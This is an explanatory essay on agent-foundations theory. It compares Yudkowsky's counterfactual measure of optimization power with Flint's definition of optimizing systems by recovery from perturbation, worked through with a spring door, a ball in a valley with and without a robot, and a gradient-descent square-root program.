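# Defining optimizing systems by recovery from perturbation instead of by what would have happened without the optimizer

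## One history, no comparison: the problem and the proposed answer

Optimization ordinarily means making something better by some measure. A computer program optimizes when it searches for the number that gives a formula its lowest value, and a delivery firm optimizes its routes by cutting the miles its vans drive. Researchers in agent foundations, a theoretical field about what goals, choices and agents are in physical terms, use the word more broadly for anything that steers part of the world toward some outcomes and away from others. This may include people, evolving populations, computer programs and perhaps trees. The researchers have no agreed definition. According to *Defining optimization*, a page in a wiki on the subject, people tend to feel that they know an optimizing system when they see one, but have found it hard to say exactly what one is.

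An older proposal defines optimization by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the optimizer. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* instead defines it by whether a system still reaches the same end after something disturbs it. Both ideas are easier to state with terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time under a fixed rule.

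### States, trajectories and basins

A door with a spring closer illustrates these terms. The *state* of a system, or its configuration, is a complete description of it at one moment. For the door, this is its angle and the speed and direction of its swing. The angle alone is not enough, since a door at 40 degrees may be opening or closing. The *law of motion* is the rule that determines how each state changes into the next. For the door, it combines the pull of the spring, the friction in the hinges and the door's weight. If the door is released at 40 degrees, it passes through 30, 20 and 10 degrees and comes to rest at zero. That sequence of states is the *trajectory* from that starting state.

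The *target set* contains the states that someone says the system tends toward. Here its only member is the state in which the door is shut and still. The *basin of attraction* contains all the starting states from which the system reaches the target set. If the closer has a catch that holds the door open at 90 degrees, a door at rest at 40 degrees is in the basin, but a door held by the catch is not.

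Let f be the law of motion in discrete time and s the starting state. The trajectory is s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on, and the basin of a target set T is the set of all starting states whose trajectories end up in T. If f is deterministic, each state has exactly one future. The door has many possible trajectories, one for each starting state, but it follows only one of them on any given occasion.

### The world without the optimizer

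People often call something an optimizer because things turned out better, by some measure, than they would have without it. This comparison, the *removal counterfactual*, compares what happened with what would have happened if the supposed optimizer had been absent or replaced by something else. The *baseline* is whatever the actual outcome is compared with.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned the comparison into a number. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a way of assigning probabilities to them. One takes the outcome that actually came about, finds the probability of doing at least that well with no optimizer around, and converts it to bits:

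optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the actual one, given no optimizer)

An outcome in the best 1/1024 of the possibilities scores 10 bits. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good and 2/8 is 1/4. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the improbabilities soon become enormous. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Scores for independent tasks also add up, so a machine that brings two separate eight-state puzzles to their single best states scores 3 bits for each and 6 for the pair.

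The essay describes the probability in two ways, which can give different results. The first counts every outcome equally, so the probability is a fraction of the list. The second is based on what tends to happen "in the absence of optimization". Suppose one of the two best of the eight outcomes occurs three times in four without any optimization. Reaching the second best then counts as 2 bits under the first description, but only −log₂ 0.75, or about 0.4 bits, under the second.

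A commenter on the essay illustrated another defect of counting with the task of compressing the human genome. The task is probably just as hard whether one searches among programs smaller than 1 gigabyte or smaller than 10. But the extra 9 gigabytes multiply the number of possible programs by about 2 to the power of 72 billion, so the same compressed file would score about 72 billion bits more. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed formulas, therefore uses a default distribution throughout, meaning a set of probabilities for how things go by default. A score of two bits then means that the default chance of doing this well was 1/4. The summary attached to a 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power* explicitly uses the optimizer's absence as the comparison, rating a process as more powerful the less likely its goals would be to come about "if that process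 were not present".

Yudkowsky also presents a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. The strength of that evidence depends on how probable the outcome is with an optimizer as well as without one. Another commenter imagined knowing in advance that any optimizer in the area would reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then count against there being an optimizer, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance alone only once in 1,024 tries.

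### One trajectory and no second branch

The difficulty lies in the condition "given no optimizer". In a deterministic world, someone who knows the complete state at noon and the law of motion can work out the state at one o'clock and will give it probability 1. The formula then gives a score of −log₂ 1, which is zero.

*Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a short post about this puzzle, illustrates it with a storm in Texas. An ancient Greek who wonders what would have happened without the storm imagines Zeus in a better mood. A weather expert who saw the storm coming three days ago must also imagine different recent weather in the neighboring states. A superintelligence can only reply that there had to be a storm. The more one knows about how an event came about, the more of the world one has to change to imagine that the event didn't happen.

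*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same difficulty for an agent choosing an action. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can treat the game as a function from button presses to results. Emmy is part of the world in which she acts, so she has no such function with which to compare actions. She takes one action, and that action is just another fact about the world. If she already knows that she will not take action A, then P(A) = 0, and the standard formula for the probability of a result B given A, P(B and A)/P(A), gives 0/0. An onlooker who is certain that an optimizer was present gets the same 0/0 when trying to condition on its absence.

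Reading "if" as formal logic does doesn't help, because it yields too many answers. Demski and Garrabrant show this with a program that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as it can. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the program takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. If its time runs out first, it takes the 10. Given enough time, it finds such a proof and takes the 5.

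The program takes the $5 instead of the $10 because it can prove the sentence "if the program takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If a proof of this sentence existed, the program would find it and take the 5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the program's own logic can prove this. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, any sentence about which the logic can prove this is itself provable. So the proof exists, and the program finds it.

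Removal counterfactuals have the same problem under that reading. "Without the gardener, the hedge would have died" is true of every hedge that had a gardener, and so is "without the gardener, the hedge would have thrived". Such a sentence is meaningful only with a rule for constructing the world without the gardener, and the actual trajectory does not contain one.

### Whether optimization vanishes once the outcome is known

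Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued over whether optimization disappears for anyone who knows enough. One commenter found it strange that learning more about an agent's inner workings should make its results less optimized. If it did, an optimization algorithm would no longer count as one for the programmer who wrote it and so knows where it will end up.

The reply treated probabilities in the Bayesian way, as degrees of belief that a person revises on evidence. Yudkowsky's number measures how surprised someone would be by the outcome if they believed there was no optimizer, though nobody has to believe this. Someone who knows about the optimizer expects it to succeed and is not surprised when it does, but their expectation doesn't make the optimizer any weaker.

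The objector still objected that nothing would ever be an optimizer to someone who knew everything, and compared the approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. The defender answered by separating the measure from the definition. Length measures how much of an object there is, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. On this account, optimization is a system's state moving up an ordering, and the bits only measure how much of it occurred.

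Another participant gave a numerical example for the Bayesian side. Someone builds a room-tidying robot and believes that, without it, the room would end up tidy with probability 1/2048. If the room ends up tidy with the robot there, the score is 11 bits. Being certain about what the robot does doesn't change the score, because 1/2048 is the probability for the room without the robot. Becoming more confident that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score.

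This answers the charge that knowledge drives every score to zero, but it doesn't explain where the 11 bits come from. In a deterministic world, someone who knew everything about the room without the robot would give "tidy" a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the robot's score would be infinite or zero. So the finite figure measures the builder's uncertainty about a room that never existed. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that choosing the default distribution is basically the entire problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but the size of that difference is close to what the measure is supposed to determine.

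### Three ways to take a hand off a door

The comparison case without the optimizer can also be defined in more than one way. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the default distribution can represent what happens if the agent does not act or if it takes some default action, and the two may be very different.

Suppose a person holds a door shut with one hand against the wind, and after a minute the door is still shut. In 31 minutes out of 32, there is a gust strong enough to open the door if nothing blocks it.

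If we delete the hand, the door stays shut with probability 1/32, so the hand scores 5 bits. If we instead freeze the hand where it is, the door is certain to stay shut and the hand scores 0. If we let the hand move at random, so that it braces the door in one minute out of four and is clear of it in the rest, the door stays shut with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/32), or about 27 percent, and the score is about 1.9 bits. The actual minute is the same in all three calculations. The score ranges from 0 to 5 bits only because we imagine something different in the hand's place each time.

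Each substitute requires further choices. If we freeze the hand, we have to choose whether to fix its position, so that it resists every gust, or its force, so that it gives way to the first gust stronger than its push. If we delete the hand but leave the rest of the person leaning forward, the person may fall against the door and hold it shut. We could delete the whole person, but then we have to decide beforehand where the optimizer ends and its surroundings begin, which a definition of "optimizer" ought to tell us.

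The participant with the tidying robot suggested running a controlled experiment instead of imagining what would have happened without the robot. The experimenter would set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in only one of them. This is a good experiment, but its designer still has to choose whether the second room contains no robot, a robot with its power off, or a robot running a scrambled program.

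Judging a thing by what would have happened without it also gives credit to anything the outcome needed. One reader of *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* accepted that an asteroid optimizes, because the collision would not have happened without it. Another pointed out that each link in a ten-link chain is fully responsible for holding the chain together, so the credit adds up to 1,000 percent. Daniel Filan's counterexamples, a bottle cap and a human liver, concern the same weakness.

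### Flint's definition

Perhaps one could drop the comparison with a world without the optimizer and study only the trajectory that occurred. *Order-theoretic optimization*, from the same wiki as *Defining optimization*, points out that a ranking of the states is enough to tell whether a trajectory climbs it. Comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function, which gives each state a numerical value. But if any ranking is allowed, the states can be ranked in the order in which a system visits them, and any trajectory that never repeats a state then climbs the whole way. Even a cup that falls off a table and smashes would count as optimizing toward its broken state.

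Flint looks at many trajectories of the same system. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a target set from any starting state in a basin of attraction, and keeps tending toward that set despite perturbations. A *perturbation* is a change made to the state from outside, after which the system follows the same law of motion as before. The target set must be small compared with the basin. Flint draws the system's boundary to include both the thing that seems to do the optimizing and the thing being optimized.

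If the law of motion is deterministic, the clause about perturbations adds less than it seems to, because a perturbed state is just a new starting state. The system reaches the target from there if the state lies inside the basin, but may not otherwise. The clause does draw attention to the ways in which the basin has to be wide. Flint grades systems accordingly, by how many dimensions of the state one can disturb without breaking the tendency and by how large a disturbance the system can absorb in each. "Small", "wide" and "tends" have no sharp thresholds, and Flint treats the difference between optimizing and not optimizing as a matter of degree.

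In the windy door example, we can now treat the person, the door and the wind as one system, perturb it, and let it run. If someone pulls the door open by ten or thirty degrees, or knocks the person's hand aside, a person who wants to keep the draft out will push the door shut again from most of these states. A wooden wedge holds the door just as well as long as nobody interferes, and if removing it leaves the door to the same wind, it scores the same 5 bits as the hand under the removal counterfactual. But if someone kicks the door open past the wedge, the door stays open, so the perturbation test distinguishes the wedge from the person.

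Deleting the hand is also a change of state, but the two approaches use altered trajectories differently. Under removal, a single altered trajectory serves as the standard, and a large gap between it and the actual outcome indicates optimization. In Flint's test, we look for optimization by checking whether many altered trajectories all reach the same small set, so we don't have to choose one of them as what would have happened by default.

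This also handles the case of an observer who knows everything. Such an observer gives each trajectory probability 1, given its start, but trajectories from a wide range of starts still converge, because convergence depends on the law of motion and not on what anyone expects. Yudkowsky measures a piece of the world after the event and infers the power of a mind from how improbable the result is. Flint's criterion applies to how the whole system moves, so an entirely predictable result can satisfy it.

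The other change is that Flint never divides the agent from its environment. Flint credits Demski and Garrabrant's work as a strong inspiration, and Emmy's situation illustrates why. She is made of the same stuff as the world around her, and no clean line separates her choices from the rest of its history. Studying the whole system makes such a line unnecessary. Flint accepts that the question "is this part the optimizer?" may then have no answer. Some systems split roughly into an engine and an object it works on, but a system that doesn't can still be an optimizing system.

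Rohin Shah, who summarized the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter* in June 2020, judged it significantly better than any previous attempt to ground optimization, but noted that it still relies on a notion of counterfactuals. Shah had argued before that a definition of optimization must take into account how a system generalizes to circumstances it didn't meet, and the essay's emphasis on robustness does that. His reservation is also correct. Nobody pulled the door open during the minute in question, so the claim that the person would have shut it again is about a trajectory that never happened. Someone also has to decide which pulls and knocks to count, and that choice can itself act as a baseline. But these counterfactuals are more manageable, because each starts from a state that one can describe completely, and the law of motion determines what follows. In the door example, one can also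 test the claim directly by pulling the door open.

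## A ball in a valley, alone and with a robot

Flint's simplest optimizing system is a ball in a small valley. The system consists of both the ball and the valley. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so the bottom is the target set and the slopes are the basin of attraction. If someone moves the ball or pushes it while it is rolling, it still ends up at the bottom.

Flint describes this basin as a set of places, but the complete state also includes the ball's velocity. A ball at the bottom will roll out of the valley if it is moving fast enough. The basin is therefore a region of positions and velocities, and the higher the ball is, the less speed it can have and still stay in the valley.

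Position and velocity are also the only variables in which Flint calls this system robust. If we carve the ball into a cube, it stops rolling and sits on the slope. This counts as a perturbation only if the state includes the ball's shape. If the state includes only position and velocity, the ball's roundness is part of the law of motion, and carving the ball changes that law. Flint avoids this problem by describing a system as a physical arrangement of matter, so that the ball and the cube are two states under the same physics. But then the state has a huge number of variables, and the ball recovers from changes in very few of them.

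### Why the ball needs friction

Let x be the position of a ball of mass 1, v its velocity and V(x) its potential energy, which is greater where the ground is higher. The slope pushes the ball with a force −V′(x), where V′ is the steepness of V, and friction slows it with a force −γv. The total energy is E = v²/2 + V(x), and it changes at the rate

dE/dt = v(−V′(x) − γv) + V′(x)v = −γv².

Without friction, γ is zero and the energy never changes. A ball released partway up one side rolls through the bottom, climbs to the same height on the other side and comes back, over and over. A push makes its swings larger or smaller, and they stay that size. Trajectories from different starting states never converge, so a frictionless ball fails Flint's test.

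With friction, the ball loses energy whenever it moves, and it can come to rest only where the ground is level. Its early motion depends on how it started, and LibreTexts' *Bifurcation and Point Attractors*, a page from an online physics textbook, calls this motion "transient". The state in which the ball settles is a *point attractor*. The lost energy warms the ball and the ground. If the state includes that heat, it raises a question about entropy that also comes up with billiard balls.

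Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page by a research group in agent foundations, defines optimizing as climbing a ranking of states. If we rank the ball's states by height, with lower ones better, the ball moves to a worse state every time it rolls up the far side, but if we rank them by total energy, again with lower ones better, the energy equation shows that it never does. So on this definition the ball optimizes for low energy but not, strictly, for low height.

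### How hard a kick the ball can take

To see how large a disturbance the ball can absorb, we need a particular landscape. Take

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2.

The landscape has two valleys, with their bottoms at x = −1 and x = 1, and a crest between them at x = 0. The potential energy is −1/4 at each bottom and 0 at the crest, so the barrier is 1/4 high. The ball rests at x = 1, and for now the target set contains only that state.

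A ball kicked to speed v has kinetic energy v²/2. It needs at least 1/4 to reach the crest, so v must be at least √(1/2), or about 0.71. After a slower kick, the ball stays in its valley and friction brings it back to x = 1.

Now suppose the kicks are random, with velocities that follow a normal distribution around zero. If the standard deviation is 0.35, a speed of 0.71 is about two standard deviations from the mean, and about 96 percent of kicks are slower than that. If the standard deviation is 1.4, the same speed is only about half a standard deviation away, and about 39 percent are slower. The ball and the valley are the same in both cases. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) points out that the probability of return depends on a class of perturbations that someone has to choose beforehand.

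Both percentages are lower bounds on how often the ball recovers. Friction takes some energy from the ball on its way up, so a kick slightly faster than 0.71 may still fail to get it over the crest. A ball that gets over may also come back. Oldham and Weigert (2015), in *Friction Causing Unpredictability*, studied how a particle with enough energy to cross such a barrier ends up in one valley or the other.

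One of their models replaces the valleys with a flat-bottomed box that has a very thin barrier in the middle. The particle loses speed only when it hits an end wall. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of its speed at each bounce and needs a speed of at least 1 to cross the barrier. A particle that starts in the right half and moves right at 1.05 leaves the wall at about 0.95, which is too slow to cross, so it stays on the right. If it starts at 1.15, it leaves the right wall at about 1.04, crosses to the left, leaves the left wall at about 0.93 and stays on the left. If it starts at 1.3, it becomes too slow to cross after three wall bounces and ends up on the right again.

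The starting speeds therefore fall into alternating bands. Oldham and Weigert show that weaker friction makes the bands narrower. If the particle keeps 99 percent of its speed at each bounce, the first band is only about 1 percent wide, so someone who measures the speed slightly less precisely than that can't predict where the particle will settle.

In this box we can calculate the actual recovery rate. If a kick is fast enough to carry the particle across the barrier, reversing the kick's direction changes which wall the particle hits first, and so which side it ends up on. If kicks to the left and right are equally likely, exactly half of the fast ones bring the particle back to its original side. With a barrier of height 1/4 and a standard deviation of 1.4, the particle recovers from the 39 percent of kicks that are too slow to cross and from half of the other 61 percent, or about 69 percent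 in total. In the curved landscape, the rate would be different and depend on the friction.

Whether the ball recovers also depends on the target set. In a valley with several low points, Flint's target set contains all of them, so a push that sends the ball to a different low point doesn't count as a failure. If our target set includes both x = −1 and x = 1, the ball recovers from every kick except the rare ones that leave it balanced exactly on the crest.

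### Adding a robot

Flint next adds to the system an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. The target is still a ball at the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, a ball on its own stops behind it, but the robot can lift the ball over. In the landscape with two valleys, a robot that wants the ball at x = 1 can fetch it from x = −1, so the system recovers even if a hard kick sends the ball there. Flint therefore calls the system with the robot more robust.

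But the robot also adds ways for the system to fail, such as a cut wire or a flipped bit in a critical part of its code. Flint points out that more microscopic changes can break this system than can break the ball and valley alone, since hardly any microscopic change stops a ball from rolling downhill.

The damage from such a change depends on how the robot fails. If the robot shuts down beside the valley, the ball still rolls to the bottom by itself, and the system is about as robust as it was without the robot. The system is less robust than that if the robot shuts down in the ball's path, or if the flipped bit reverses a sign in the robot's calculations so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

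Robustness therefore doesn't give a single ranking of systems. We could call one system more robust than another only if it recovers from every perturbation the other recovers from, and at least one more. Neither system here would then rank above the other. The robot gets the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, but a flipped bit can make the robot fail, and the ball alone has no bits to flip.

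To get a single score, we have to decide how often each disturbance happens. Suppose every disturbance is either a random kick or a flipped bit that reverses the robot's goal. The ball alone recovers from 69 percent of kicks, as in the box, and flipped bits don't affect it. The system with the robot recovers from every kick but from no flipped bits. If p is the fraction of disturbances that are kicks, the ball alone scores 1 − 0.31p and the system with the robot scores p. The robot improves the score only if more than about 77 percent of the disturbances are kicks.

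### Changing the target

A robot with a reversed goal may still be very persistent. If someone blocks its way to the highest point, it finds another way there. The whole system still tends toward a small target set, but a different one. *Retargetability* is how small a change is enough to make a system tend toward a different target set.

Flint's example is a robot that moves a vase to a certain place. If someone changes a few of its memory registers, the robot moves the vase somewhere else and overcomes obstacles just as well. Tampering with its sensors can have the same effect. If the robot's camera makes x = −1 look like x = 1, the robot will take our ball to the wrong valley. But damage to its motors will usually just stop it. When the ball is alone, the shape of the ground determines its target, so changing the target usually requires reshaping the ground.

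Flint says that a microscopic change cannot *generally* redirect the ball. The qualification is necessary because when the ball is balanced near the crest at x = 0, a tiny push determines which valley it rolls into. Once it has settled in a valley, for example at x = 1, moving it to the other takes a kick with a speed of at least 0.71. So retargetability depends on the current state as well as on the kind of system. The ball can also settle in only two valleys, while the robot's memory can specify any place the robot can reach.

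Flint suggests that this kind of change may point to something like the concept of an agent. Someone who can change a system's target without making it less robust can give it a target of their own, but this is a weakness for anyone who wants the system to keep its original target. The system with the reversed sign fails if we test whether the ball still reaches the bottom, but passes if we test whether it can reliably pursue something else.

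### What removing the robot would show

The removal counterfactual is hard to apply to the ball alone, because there is no agent to remove. If we remove the ball, there is no final position to rank. We could replace the valley with flat ground. Suppose the valley is 64 meters wide, its lowest meter is the target, and someone puts the ball down at a random point. On flat ground the ball would be in the target meter with probability 1/64, so the valley scores 6 bits. If we instead replace the valley with a hill that peaks at the target, the ball would almost never stay there, and the score would be much higher.

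The robot is easier to remove, but removing it from an unobstructed valley changes nothing. The ball would have reached the bottom anyway, so the score is −log₂ 1, or zero. This is a fair measure of what the robot did on that occasion, because it did nothing. But a robot with a dead battery also scores zero. The working robot makes a difference only on trajectories that didn't occur, such as one where somebody blocks the slope.

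Including the possible barrier in the default distribution doesn't distinguish the two robots when no barrier appears. If a barrier stops the ball one time in eight when there is no robot, reaching the bottom scores −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits. The formula uses only the actual outcome and the probabilities without a robot, so when the ball rolls down unaided, the robot with the dead battery also gets 0.19 bits. To tell the robots apart, we have to block the slope and watch what each one does, which is Flint's test.

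Philosophers of action have discussed a similar case, in which a driver lets a car coast downhill and never touches the wheel because they are happy with its speed and direction. On one influential view, the driver is still in control, because they are ready to steer if the car goes off course and would do so more or less effectively.

Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, defends a related kind of explanation in social science. Sociologists have explained religious rituals by the solidarity they promote, but it is usually unclear how that benefit could have caused the rituals. Pettit argues that it is legitimate to explain why a pattern is resilient without explaining why it arose or what has sustained it. In the same way, the robot explains why a barrier would not have stopped the ball from reaching the bottom of the valley, even though gravity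 explains why the ball got there.

### Whether a rolling ball should count

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, so the rolling ball counts as a weak case of it. The ball is at one end of a series of systems that can recover from more and more kinds of disturbance, up to the ball with a capable robot.

*Defining optimization*, from the same group as the glossary, lists simple attractors among the difficult cases. Most definitions of optimization include them, but people are usually interested in optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is none of these. The group still counts attractors as optimizers, but considers them boring and agents more interesting. One argument for this broad definition is that if agents are a special kind of optimizer, we should understand optimizers in general first. The glossary distinguishes agents from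 a ball rolling into a valley by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about a change, but it doesn't offer a test for trying.

A critic of Flint's essay objected that the definition is just the ordinary mathematical attractor and leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer toward its goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The critic's concern was partly practical, since a category that includes the rolling ball also includes bacteria spreading an infection and a warming climate, and these dangers need very different responses from the danger posed by an agent.

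The perturbation test can capture part of this difference. If the state includes the shape of the ground, moving the hills is a perturbation. The ball alone will settle at x = 1 only if there is still a low point there and the ball starts on a slope leading down to it, while a capable robot could take it to x = 1 in many landscapes. But a robot with a built-in map of every landscape could pass the test as well as one that had to learn its way around, so the test doesn't show whether the system learns.

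Others have wanted to require retargetability. In an online argument over whether water flowing downhill optimizes anything, one participant said no, because it is hard to imagine giving the water a different "downhill". The same person might have accepted iron balls rolling on a table with magnets underneath, since someone could move the magnets. The opponent replied that flowing water can find low points of any function of one or two variables if someone shapes the surface to match, and asked where the usual definitions of optimization mention retargetability. I don't think the magnet example provides a sharp boundary either.

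 Digging a new valley also changes where the water goes, and it differs from moving a magnet mainly in how much work it takes.

Dovetail lists robustness and retargetability as separate measures, but defines them only for systems that contain an optimizer, meaning a specific region we can credit with the optimization. The ball in the valley has no obvious region of this kind, so under Dovetail's definitions we could measure how far the ball moves up the ordering and how long it takes, but not how robust it is. Flint's approach needs no such region. We can measure the ball's robustness by the kicks it recovers from, and the kick calculation shows that at x = 1 it returns from any kick slower than 0.71.

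## A program that finds the square root of two

The first example in *The ground of optimization* is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It looks for the lowest point of the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² equals 2 and positive otherwise. The program uses *gradient descent*. It stores an estimate x, calculates the slope of the function there, moves the estimate a short way downhill, and repeats this until the slope is almost zero. The slope is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of η each pass replaces x with

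x − 4ηx(x² − 2).

With a step size of 0.01 and a first estimate of 1, the next three estimates are 1.04, 1.078 and 1.114. Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites 1.114 with 5. The next pass gives 0.4, and after that the estimates climb toward 1.414 again. As in any deterministic system, overwriting the estimate with 5 has the same effect as starting at 5. According to Flint, the interruption may change how many passes the program needs but not its final answer.

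### Why most programs don't recover

Flint says that overwriting a variable in most programs either has no effect, because the program doesn't use it, or causes a crash or a wrong answer. For example, if someone sets the running total to 5 after a program has added the first 60 of 100 numbers, the program adds the other 40 to 5 and prints the wrong sum. The running total was the only record of the first 60 numbers, and no later step goes back to them.

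The square-root program doesn't depend on its estimate in this way. Each pass compares x² with the 2 in the code to determine which way to move x, whatever its previous value. The code is much more fragile. If someone changes the 2 to a 3, the program finds the square root of 3 just as reliably, and most other changes to the code break it.

In *Correctness Attraction* (2016), Danglot, Preux and colleagues measured how often ordinary programs still produce correct output after a disturbance. They took ten short Java programs and changed one value once during each run. The final output was still correct in about 68 percent of nearly 3 million runs. When they added 1 to an integer, 66 percent of runs stayed correct, but when they switched a true-or-false value, only 37 percent did.

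The programs also differed widely in how often they still gave correct answers. One that finds the roots of polynomials was correct in 90 percent of runs after the first kind of change and 84 percent after the second. For one that computes MD5 hashes, which are a sort of fingerprint for data, the figures were 29 percent and about 1 percent. Programs that solve optimization problems were not always robust. One for linear regression, which finds the best fit to a set of points, was correct in 47 percent of runs after the first kind of change and 0.04 percent after the second.

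So most programs are less fragile than Flint suggests, at least under small changes. Flint had arbitrary new values in mind, but adding 1 is about the smallest change one can make to an integer. Many of the surviving runs also had nothing to recover from. In a compression program, for instance, the change made a table one entry too long, and the program never looked up the extra entry. A sorting program came closer to the recovery Flint describes. When a change made one of its loops stop early, the program did more rounds of sorting and still put the list in order.

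### Where each estimate leads

With a step size of 0.01, each pass multiplies x by 1.08 − 0.04x². This multiplier is positive for any x between 0 and √27 (about 5.2), so an estimate that starts in that range stays positive. After one pass the estimate is at most 2.16, and it then approaches √2 without overshooting. Close to √2, each pass removes about 16 percent of the remaining error.

Negative estimates mirror positive ones, so −1 leads to −√2. An estimate of 0 stays at 0 because the function is level there, even though 0 is the top of a hump between two low points. Beyond √52, or about 7.2, the multiplier is below −1, so each pass changes the estimate's sign and moves it further from zero. An estimate of 8 goes to −11.8 and then to 53.6.

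If the estimate starts between 5.2 and 7.2, it changes sign at least once before it settles. From 6, it goes to −2.16 and then settles at the negative root. From 7, it goes to −6.16, then to 2.70, and then settles at the positive root. The starting values that lead to the two roots form alternating bands, much like the starting speeds of the particle in the box with a barrier, and the bands get narrower toward 7.2.

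The function has the same shape as the ball's two-valley landscape, on a different scale. Friction eventually stops the ball, however hard the kick, but gradient descent moves in jumps proportional to the slope. Far from zero, the slope is so steep that each jump lands at a higher point on the other side.

Now suppose that only the positive root counts as the target, and that someone overwrites the estimate with a number chosen uniformly at random from some range. If the range is 0.1 to 5, the program always recovers. If it is −5 to 5, the program recovers half the time. If it is −100 to 100, only 7.2 percent of the range lies inside the outer limit, and by symmetry half of that leads to each root, so the program recovers about 3.6 percent of the time. Only the perturbation set differs between the three cases.

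If both the positive and negative roots count, the last two figures double. Counting both may be reasonable for someone who wants any number whose square is 2, but not for someone who expects the positive square root.

### Smaller and larger steps

Flint's code uses a step size of 0.001. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out what gradient descent does at any step size on a function that differs from this one only in scale. When the results are converted to the square-root program, they show that if the step size η is below 1/8, every estimate with absolute value below √(2 + 1/(2η)) leads to one of the two roots, except 0 and isolated values that land exactly on 0. A step changes the estimate's sign when the estimate's absolute value exceeds √(2 + 1/(4η)).

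| Range of overwritten values | Recovery with step size 0.01 | Recovery with step size 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 5 | 100% | 100% |
| −5 to 5 | 50% | 50% |
| −100 to 100 | 3.6% | 11.2% |

With Flint's step size, the outer limit is about 22.4. If someone overwrites the estimate with 30, it grows so fast that Python stops with an error on the seventh pass. Flint expects this kind of failure from ordinary programs. A smaller step size moves the limit outward but never removes it. No step size below 1/8 brings an estimate of −1 to the positive root.

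In a more general version of the example, Flint assumes that the function is convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere, and says that gradient descent will then certainly reach the lowest point eventually. Convexity rules out a second valley, but gradient descent can still diverge if it starts too far from the lowest point. On the convex function x⁴, with a step size of 0.01, it diverges from every starting point more than about 7.1 from zero.

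Flint describes the starting states of the square-root program as those in which the estimate is any number the computer can represent, which is far too broad. Standard 64-bit numbers go up to about 10³⁰⁸ and are densest near zero, so about half of them are smaller than 1 in size. If each is equally likely, 49.8 percent are beyond the outer limit of Flint's program. Another 48.5 percent are so close to zero that the slope is also almost zero, and the program stops at once. The other 1.7 percent are split between the two roots, so the program recovers the positive root about 0.8 percent of the time.

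The program's final answer depends slightly on whether it approaches √2 from below or above, although Flint also says that with enough time to converge it will be identical to the last bit. The code as written stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size, which leaves the answer about 0.6 billionths from √2, on the side it approached from. Running the program longer would bring the two answers closer together but not make them identical, because about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ from the root the steps become so small that the computer rounds them to nothing. The difference hardly matters in practice, but it means that the target set has to be a small interval around √2 and not a single number.

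Steps larger than 0.125 cause a different problem, because even an estimate very close to √2 moves away from it. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) identifies five phases of gradient descent as the step size grows, and the error in the square, x² − 2, follows the paper's equation exactly. Up to a step size of about 0.104, this error shrinks on every pass. From there to 0.125, it still shrinks to zero but sometimes grows along the way. Larger steps produce repeating cycles and then chaos, and beyond 0.25 the estimate diverges from almost every starting point.

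At 0.14, for example, the estimate ends up alternating between about 1.12 and 1.59, and it returns to this cycle after a small disturbance. Flint allows a target set to be a cycle, so the program still counts as an optimizing system, but neither number is the square root of 2. A program can therefore pass the perturbation test without finding the right answer.

### A solver with no estimate to disturb

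One reader of Flint's essay objected that a program can optimize without improving an estimate step by step. Consider the function 3x² − 12x + 20. Its slope is 6x − 12, which is zero when x is 2, so a program can find the exact lowest point with some algebra and one division, without an intermediate estimate. If someone changes the 12 to an 18 just before the division, the program returns 3. It also doesn't correct the answer if someone overwrites it afterward.

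Gradient descent on the same function, with a step size of 0.1, replaces x with 0.4x + 1.2 on each pass and reaches 2 from any start. The two programs give the same answer, but only gradient descent passes Flint's test. Yudkowsky's formula gives both programs the same score, which is 64 bits if the memory cell would otherwise hold a random 64-bit pattern and only one pattern represents the best answer.

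Flint found the case fascinating and replied that such one-shot methods are rare. The square root of 2 supports his claim. Setting the slope 4x(x² − 2) to zero gives 0, √2 and −√2, but getting √2 in digits still requires calculating a square root, which was the original problem.

One-shot methods aren't rare for every kind of problem, though. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares means solving a set of linear equations, and the answer has an exact formula. Lippert's *Non-linear optimization* lists several direct methods for solving linear equations, along with iterative ones. The work a direct method takes usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the unknowns multiplies the work by about eight. This is a good reason to use iterative methods on large problems, but direct methods are still practical on small ones.

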